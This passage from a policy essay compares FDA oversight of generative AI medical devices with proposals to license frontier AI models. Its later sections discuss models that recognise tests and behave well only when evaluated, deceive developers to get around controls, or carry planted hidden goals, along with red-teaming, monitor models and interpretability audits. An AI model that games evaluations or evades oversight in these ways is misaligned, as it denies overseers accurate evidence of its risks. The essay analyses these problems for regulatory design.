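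Lenz finds a gap at an earlier step, when the manufacturer specifies what the product should do. Manufacturers normally derive their pass marks from this specification, but FDA does not discuss how to write one for software whose output varies. A company that makes drafting software could therefore pass all ten kinds of test against standards it had set too low.

### Five ways to confirm the results with patients

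FDA accepts that benchmark results may not predict how a device will perform in a clinic. It therefore adds a second stage, clinical confirmation, with five possible approaches. It would not require a prospective study of every device.

- **Retrospective evaluation.** The company runs the product on stored X-rays and compares the drafts with the original reports and the patients' later diagnoses.
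- **Shadow deployment.** The product drafts reports on current patients, but nobody treating them sees the drafts.
- **Standardised patient interactions.** Trained actors play patients. This suits a medical chatbot much better than software that reads X-rays.
- **Clinician adjudication.** Radiologists judge drafts from real cases, possibly without knowing whether a person or the software wrote each one.
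- **Prospective study.** Radiologists use the drafts in their work while researchers record what happens, if necessary in a randomised trial.

Innolitics presents these in order of increasing rigour. For a drafting product, the most important difference is whether radiologists use the drafts during the test. In a shadow deployment, a company can measure how many drafts contain a serious error, but not how many of those errors radiologists would correct before signing.

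With invented numbers, suppose radiologists working alone make a serious error in 3% of reports. If they catch a share *c* of the serious errors in the drafts and add none of their own:

serious errors in signed reports = 5% × (1 − *c*)

Radiologists would have to catch 40% of the drafts' errors to match their unaided error rate. If they caught 80%, the error rate would fall to 1%, and if they caught 20%, it would rise to 4%. The same software could make care better or worse, depending on how carefully radiologists read its drafts. This is where mammography software went wrong. A company could test for the problem before sale with a reader study that compares signed reports written with and without drafts. WSGR notes that FDA recognises it may be right to measure the clinician and the AI together.

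FDA has not settled what level of performance would be good enough. It could compare a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". It also asks whether to compare the device with what would happen without it, such as a long wait for a specialist. This last comparison could justify a mediocre drafting product in a hospital with no radiologist at night. FDA would then have to limit the intended use to such hospitals, or other hospitals would buy the product to replace something better.

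The agency also asks how large these studies should be. They would have to be large to detect rare but serious errors. If testers find no serious errors in 300 drafts, the median test size in two of the earlier audits, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a hospital system that produces 100,000 reports a year would have 1,000 serious errors.

### What the foundation model's developer could disclose

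A device company that uses another company's model often cannot see how that model was trained. FDA has proposed a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, which would let the model's developer send confidential information directly to FDA. Device companies could then refer to that information in their applications with the developer's permission.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what the file might contain, including the model's architecture, the source of its training data, its known failures, its performance on health benchmarks and across patient groups, and a commitment to announce updates. One file could serve many applications, but it would not clear the model for any medical use. Each device company would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

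The commitment to announce updates might be the most useful part. If a supplier replaces the model behind a drafting product, the test results no longer apply to the model radiologists are using. Innolitics advises device companies to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version and to receive notice of changes. A company could also rerun the premarket benchmarks after each update and compare the scores. A predetermined change control plan might cover some of these updates.

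FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are probably a small market for a company selling a general-purpose model, and a file that records the model's failures could embarrass the company if it leaked. FDA could give developers a stronger reason by asking device companies for more testing when no file exists. Those companies would then prefer suppliers that had submitted one.

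Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems. A European device company is therefore legally entitled to some information about the model. Under FDA's proposal, the agency might see much more, but the device company might see nothing.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

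FDA is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about some generative devices if their makers monitor them more closely after sale. The monitoring could include regular benchmark tests, reviews of sampled real outputs by independent clinicians, and checks for drift. FDA asks whether other AI systems could do part of this work, and how to evaluate those systems.

Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study done before sale measures one version of a model on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. It adds that monitoring continues after the model changes and can catch failures nobody thought to test for.

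This argument is stronger for report drafting than for cancer screening, because a radiologist can often find an error by comparing the draft with the image. Suppose reviewers normally find serious errors in 3% of drafts, and an update raises the rate to 5%. If they check 500 drafts a month, they have roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting the change in the first month, with about a 5% risk of a false alarm. In the earlier example, detecting a five-point fall in the sensitivity of screening software took 50,000 exams.

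But if the product drafts 10,000 reports in that month, about 200 more of them will contain serious errors before anyone reacts. Reviewers would also miss cancers they cannot see on the image. Monitoring can limit how long a bad product stays in use, and it makes sense for changes companies could not have foreseen. It is a poor reason to skip a reader study that would have shown before sale whether radiologists correct the drafts.

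Lenz adds that FDA has made a similar offer before. Its guidance on weighing benefits and risks said that data collected after sale might allow it to authorise a device despite remaining questions about effectiveness. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to do this, and the monitoring proposals might need new legal powers. FDA's refusal of Harrison.ai's petition also suggests caution, although under the monitoring proposals, unlike the petition, FDA could still examine the product and the monitoring plan before sale.

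### Where the comments disagree

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, about ten times as many as for Harrison.ai's petition. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and developers of foundation models, supports the two axes. It wants FDA to refine them and use them to decide how much evidence a device needs. It also wants FDA to exclude software that does not legally count as a device, and warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

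Provider groups are more concerned about who will answer for mistakes. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that these groups want FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because they see the makers as best equipped to evaluate the tools. If the proposed exchange means that companies test less before sale and hospitals do most of the monitoring, the cost of finding faults moves from the developer to the provider.

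Trading lighter review before sale for stronger monitoring afterwards could be difficult. An earlier FDA consultation on monitoring drew more than 100 comments. Healthcare Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, while industry groups opposed universal requirements. If companies accept lighter review for generative devices but resist binding duties to monitor them, FDA would give up evidence before sale and get little in return. FDA could avoid this by authorising devices only with a funded monitoring plan and an agreed error rate at which sales stop, if it has or obtains the power to do so.

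Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports some lawyers' doubts about whether FDA has the authority to oversee devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and concern that regulators' roles could become confused. The problem is less acute for a product that drafts reports for a radiologist to sign than for one that diagnoses patients on its own.

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA intends to use the responses to develop future guidance. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, and notes that FDA authorised the first predetermined change control plans well before it finished its guidance on them. FDA could likewise authorise a product that drafts reports before it finishes guidance on generative devices. If the first such product takes the De Novo route, its special controls would bind later products of that type, even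 if FDA had not yet decided how to regulate generative devices in general.

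## What carries over to general-purpose frontier models

FDA's ideas for generative devices still depend on a company selling a product for a medical purpose. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have no single purpose. One model may write software, explain a blood test and plan a holiday, and its developer may use it for research long before anyone else can. People have nevertheless proposed for almost a decade that governments approve powerful AI roughly as FDA approves drugs and devices.

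### Proposals to borrow from FDA

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt made an early case for a specialist federal agency that could keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe. He argued that courts, which act only after harm has occurred, would cope badly with algorithms whose behaviour is hard to predict.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) applied FDA's approach to foundation models and argued that the burden of proof should fall on developers. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) stressed that requiring approval gives companies a strong motive to satisfy the regulator. A drug company that fails to do so cannot sell its drug, whereas a rich technology company can budget for fines. That motive was not enough in the case of mammography software, where R2 Technology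 produced the evidence FDA wanted but FDA had not asked for the right evidence.

The most careful comparison is Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define "approval regulation" as a regime in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Because the regulator can veto a product based on its test results, the company has a reason to test properly. A company with more products on the way also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether this is the best way to regulate medicine, but ask what conditions it depends on and whether frontier AI meets them.

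| What approval depends on | Drugs and devices | Frontier models in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A product the regulator can define | A molecule, or a device of a known type | Many people can change how a model behaves after its release |
| Harms that tests can measure | Liver damage, for example | Some harms may be ones nobody has imagined |
| Tests the regulator can see | Companies must register a drug before trials in people | Developers share little and may not document all their tests |
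| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers rarely pay for unapproved products | Large training runs need huge data centres, but later changes do not |

They stress that none of this makes approval impossible, since new policies or changes in the industry could supply what is missing.

### The argument in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer and the maker of the Claude models, was asking for something close to regulatory approval of frontier models. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, compares frontier AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and bases its proposal on the US aviation regulator. Outside testers would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block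 the model's release.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) extends the plan to models that nobody outside the company can use. According to the summary in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), developers would assess each frontier model when they started training it or using it internally, and the government could stop a training run. Parekh calls this "something close to a license to train". Amodei still opposes a general pause in development.

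David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that evaluations and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and don't suit the many small custom models businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

The history of device regulation partly supports Sacks. R2 hoped that premarket approval would drive out its weaker rivals. But a threshold on computing or revenue would exempt most of the small models Sacks has in mind. His objection is stronger for a company that adapts a frontier model, if the law treats the adapted version as a new model. Exempting small companies would still let large developers write the tests, so a better remedy for regulatory capture would be to stop them from doing so.

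Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the plan but calls even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that an industry competing for customers and investors can restrain itself.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect very capable models to remain widely available. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they argue for focusing instead on defences that work regardless of which model an attacker uses, and they regard resilience as the most neglected of these. Refusing approval to one model achieves little if people can download similar ones. Imaging regulators rarely face this problem, because hospitals buy from companies that the law can reach. The argument is weaker for the most capable models, which only a handful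 of companies can train. Delaying their release would also give others time to build the defences that Kapoor and colleagues want.

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that US legislation had largely stalled but that Democrats would take control of both houses in January.

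### What the law already requires

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the first two laws in the table, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the third.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | None required |
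| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | Test the model, including by attacking it, reduce risks, secure it, report serious incidents | The European Commission can evaluate the model itself |

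None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Amodei describes the three American ones as transparency laws. They resemble Europe's old self-declaration for Class I software, except that the public can read a developer's safety framework. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but only after its release.

### Intended use: dangers instead of a purpose

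FDA judges all of a device's evidence against its intended use. A frontier developer could offer only something like "answers questions and carries out tasks", which has the same problem as a scanner's intended use to "produce diagnostic images of the body" but is far broader. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper avoids this problem by evaluating each finished medical product instead of the underlying model. That makes sense for a hospital's drafting software, but it would miss misuse such as building a weapon, because nobody would submit that use for review.

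A regulator could instead test for specific dangers, whatever the model is for. Drug regulators already do this. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which many kinds of drugs can cause and researchers have long known how to measure. For AI, the dangers to test for would be those in Amodei's four areas.

FDA weighs a device's probable risks against its probable benefits, and doctors accept a toxic drug if it treats a deadly cancer. Without a stated purpose, the regulator has no particular benefit to weigh against the risks, so it would have to decide how much danger is acceptable in absolute terms. Aviation regulators do roughly that when they certify an aeroplane without considering why its passengers are travelling.

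Specialist regulators could still oversee specific uses, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that a company building on someone else's model often lacks the information to test it thoroughly. The duty of the model's developer to disclose is therefore as important in banking or education as in medicine.

### Reference standards exist for some dangers

A biopsy settles whether a mammogram showed cancer. Evaluators can test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks nearly as well, by having it attack a copy of a computer system with a known weakness and seeing whether it breaks in.

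Nobody can directly test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Evaluators can instead give beginners a harmless laboratory task that uses a similar technique, let half of them use the model, and compare the groups. This is essentially a reader study, and it has the same weakness, which is that participants know they are being tested and may use the model differently from someone with months to spend and a reason to hide.

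Loss of control has no reference standard. Carpenter and Ezell draw on the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. They add that people tend to treat the worst harm on record as the worst that could happen. For example, the stress tests banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

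Kapoor and colleagues see a related gap in tests of whether AI can automate research. Models have improved quickly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in the team's own open-ended test. A regulator that relied on easily checked tasks would learn less about dangers that are harder to score.

If a panel of experts agreed that a model was trying to evade its instructions, that would show only that they share a view. The panel could read records of the model's behaviour and vote, much as the IDx-DR trial used three graders in place of a perfect answer. But eye specialists know what early disease looks like because they have seen where it leads in thousands of patients, and nobody has comparable experience of AI systems escaping human control.

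### Pass marks and sealed tests

IDx-DR's trial had a pass mark of 85% sensitivity before the first patient enrolled. It is hard to justify any particular pass mark for a frontier model. If a model raises a beginner's chance of completing a laboratory task from 10% to 15%, reasonable people could disagree about whether that increase is too large.

They can still agree to set the figure before testing. The 85% threshold for IDx-DR was a judgement too, and much of its value came from the fact that the company could not change it after seeing the result. QuantX's maker had more flexibility because it had not specified which of two calculations would decide whether the device passed. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish the thresholds it uses, but it chooses them itself and may revise them later if it publishes its reasons.

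An episode from mid-2026 shows the problem with having no pass mark. After Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic found the order so hard to apply that it shut the models down. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that no one knows what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Although it dislikes FDA-style approval for AI, it concedes that FDA must at least give technical reasons tied to specific risks. Cato's criticism supports agreeing on the test and the pass mark beforehand.

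Sealed test data, which a developer cannot see before the test, carries over with little change. The risk that test questions leak into training data, which Carpenter and Ezell also raise, is greater than in imaging because developers train on such large collections of text. Questions about weapons should stay secret anyway. An outside body could write new questions for each round and run the model on its own computers, without showing the questions to the developer. Secrecy prevents cheating, but it does not help if the test writers overlooked the danger.

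### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose evaluators run *n* independent tests and see no serious failures. The highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

With 300 clean tests, *p* is about 1%. For rarer failures, the number of tests rises in proportion.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
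|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

A 1% upper bound on the failure rate may be tolerable for a device that reads a few thousand scans a year, especially if a radiologist checks the results. A general-purpose model that handles 100 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day even if its failure rate were one in a million.

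Developers have an advantage over device companies because they can test a model without recruiting patients. If a program can run and score each test for a dollar, a large developer can easily afford three million tests. But if an expert has to spend half an hour on each result, the same job would occupy about 750 people full-time for a year.

The calculation also requires independent tests. Suppose evaluators write 1,000 scenarios and a program produces 3,000 variants of each. Variants of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is only 0.1, the three million tests carry about as much information as:

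3,000,000 / (1 + 2,999 × 0.1) ≈ 10,000 independent tests

The bound is then about one in 3,300 instead of one in a million. Extra variants soon stop helping, just as extra readers do when they all read the same mammograms, so the evaluators need new scenarios.

### Attackers, recognised tests and missing clinicians

A failure rate of one in a million, even if accurate, applies only to users who aren't looking for failures. Patients don't try to fool a mammogram, but someone attacking a general-purpose model can use a program to reword a forbidden request a million times. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-million chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 63%. Other attackers can then reuse the successful wording, which may work for them nearly every time.

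For deliberate attacks, evaluators can measure the effort needed to make a model misbehave instead of how often it fails. In red-teaming, skilled people try to cause such misbehavior, and a useful result might be that 40 specialists with full access each spent 200 hours and found no way to do it. Safes are rated in a similar way. Such a result supports a claim about attackers with similar skill and time, and it goes out of date when someone invents a new technique.

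A model may also recognise a test. Carpenter and Ezell raise the concern that training might lead advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. Imagine a model that does something dangerous in 1% of real tasks but recognises 95% of tests and behaves properly in those. Evaluators would see a failure rate of 0.05%, and the chance of a perfect score in 300 tests would be:

0.9995³⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

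More tests of the same kind would only make evaluators more confident in a figure that is 20 times too low. The best solution is to make tests indistinguishable from real work, by replaying real tasks or checking random samples of what the model does in ordinary use. The shadow deployments that FDA suggests for generative devices would serve the same purpose. However, it is hard to build a convincing simulated environment for a model that acts over several days.

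Frontier models increasingly work as agents, carrying out long series of steps that nobody reads. By the reasoning of FDA's first deep learning decisions, they would need a prospective trial, as IDx-DR did, rather than only tests on stored scans, which were enough for ContaCT. Clinicians were an imperfect safeguard anyway, as stroke alerts and unmarked cancers showed. Developers can use a second model to monitor the first and stop suspicious actions, and unlike a radiologist, it can read everything. But two models with similar training may miss the same problems.

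### Outside reviewers and models that nobody sells

Independent review does not depend on any feature of medical images, but it does need people with the right skills, access to the product and the power to reject it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that frontier AI developers face nothing similar. Amodei uses the same comparison in proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the kind of access employees have. Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank examiners have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who works at the company's invitation can report a problem but cannot make the company fix it.

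Companies may neglect duties that no one enforces, as has happened in medicine. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies.

Opponents fear that officials would use such powers against companies they dislike. The Cato Institute considers this risk especially high for AI because models produce speech. A statute could limit the risk by confining the regulator to named dangers, requiring it to publish its reasons and letting companies appeal. The institute finds all three safeguards missing from the White House's informal process. FDA's decision summaries are a good example of published reasons, since anyone can read how narrowly QuantX passed.

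In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval protects a device maker from many lawsuits under state law. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation, by contrast, should not shield a developer from liability. Amodei's rule is better because reviewers will miss things, as they did with mammography software.

The timing of review is a harder problem. An imaging network can do little harm before a hospital uses it, so FDA can wait for an application. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed medical product mostly sits on the shelf, while a thief could copy a failed model and use it. The developer can also use the failed model to write code, run experiments or build the next model. VandeHei and Allen report that many staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic think releasing the companies' strongest current in-house models would be unsafe.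 A regulator that reviewed products only before sale might never see those models.

Drug law addresses this objection by regulating drugs well before they are sold. A company needs FDA's permission even to test a new drug on people. An equivalent for AI would apply once a developer starts training a model or using it internally. SB 53 takes a small step in this direction by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Amodei's plan, which would go much further, includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days.

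### Fixed versions for some models

Frontier developers can lock a model's weights, the internal values that training produces, under a version name that customers can request. But developers can still change the instructions, filters and tools around the model, and customers can add more. Carpenter and Ezell warn that both further training and the software around a model can alter its risks.

For a model that runs only on the developer's computers, a predetermined change control plan could work much as it does for devices. The developer might agree beforehand that it may tighten a filter at any time, must rerun the cyberattack tests before giving the model a new tool, and must apply again if it trains the model further on biology. Deciding which changes are small would be the hard part, because a tool that lets a model run programs could affect almost everything it does, whereas a new scanner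 affects one kind of image.

A developer cannot keep a model fixed after publishing its weights for anyone to download, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. Evaluators could respond by testing the worst version instead of the released one. They would retrain the model for a dangerous task, within a set budget, and measure how capable it became. A low score would be reassuring about attackers with a similar budget. A high score should weigh heavily against publishing the weights, because publication cannot be reversed.

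### Incident reports: faster, but for fewer events

The new laws on frontier models set reporting deadlines at least as short as those for devices. The EU deadlines for frontier models come from the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act itself requires reports "without undue delay".

| | Death | Other serious events | Most urgent |
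|---|---|---|---|
| Devices, United States | 30 days | 30 days | 5 working days |
| Devices, EU | 10 days | Usually 15 days | 2 days |
| Frontier models, California | 15 days | 15 days | 24 hours, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Frontier models, New York | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Frontier models, EU code | 10 days | 5 days for a serious security breach, 15 for serious harm to health | 2 days, for disruption of critical infrastructure |

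The definitions of a reportable event matter more than the reporting deadlines. A device maker must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause serious harm if it happened again. California's law mostly covers deaths, injuries and harm from a catastrophe, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. This is the closest thing in the law to a malfunction report, and it could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

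Clinicians rarely reported wrong answers from imaging software, and AI misuse would be even harder for its victims to detect. A company that loses money to a cyberattack cannot tell which model helped the attacker, and the attacker will not disclose it.

Frontier developers that run their own models can search records of what the models did, subject to privacy rules. Device makers are less well placed to do this because hospitals keep the scans. If one customer reports that an agent deleted files without permission, the developer can look for the same behaviour in millions of other records. A regulator could therefore require a search for similar cases with each report, instead of waiting for more complaints. Developers can't run this search for downloaded models, which run on other people's computers.

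### Do explanations deserve more weight here?

The case for relying on measured accuracy instead of explanations in imaging devices depends on being able to count how many cancers a model finds. Alex John London's comparison with aspirin similarly depends on doctors having been able to see patients get better. There are no such results for loss of control, and a model that recognises when it is being tested could undermine the tests used instead.

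This makes evidence from inside the model more valuable, if it is reliable. Interpretability research studies what a network's internal activity means. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell wrote that researchers mostly used these methods on small models, and that it was unclear whether they could reveal much about large ones. The field has since found practical uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to reach, so Anthropic's interpretability team is turning to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic's monitors for models in use now build on these tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

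A tool that translates a model's internals into fluent text could mislead as a heatmap can, by giving a plausible account that doesn't match what the model does. Evaluators can check for this by training some models to pursue a hidden goal, leaving others unaltered, and asking investigators who don't know which is which to find the altered ones, with and without the tool.

Suppose investigators with the tool detect 80% of the planted goals and wrongly accuse 5% of the normal models. If they thought a new model had a 10% chance of a hidden goal, a clean result would lower that to:

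(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

That is useful to know, but it holds only if accidental goals are as easy to find as planted ones. If the tool detects only 30% of accidental goals, a clean result lowers the chance of one from 10% to 7.6%. Nobody can measure that detection rate without a supply of real cases, so the missing reference standard is a problem for interpretability too.

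Defenders of interpretability tools can fairly reply that behavioural tests have the same gap, and that a model's internal activity may be harder to disguise than its answers. Using both methods is better than using one because they fail in different ways, but a regulator could still treat their results differently. FDA already accepts that isolated case reports can raise doubts about a device but cannot establish that it is safe. The same rule would suit interpretability now. Signs of deception inside a model would be a good reason to stop its release and investigate, but a clean result would not excuse the developer from any other test.
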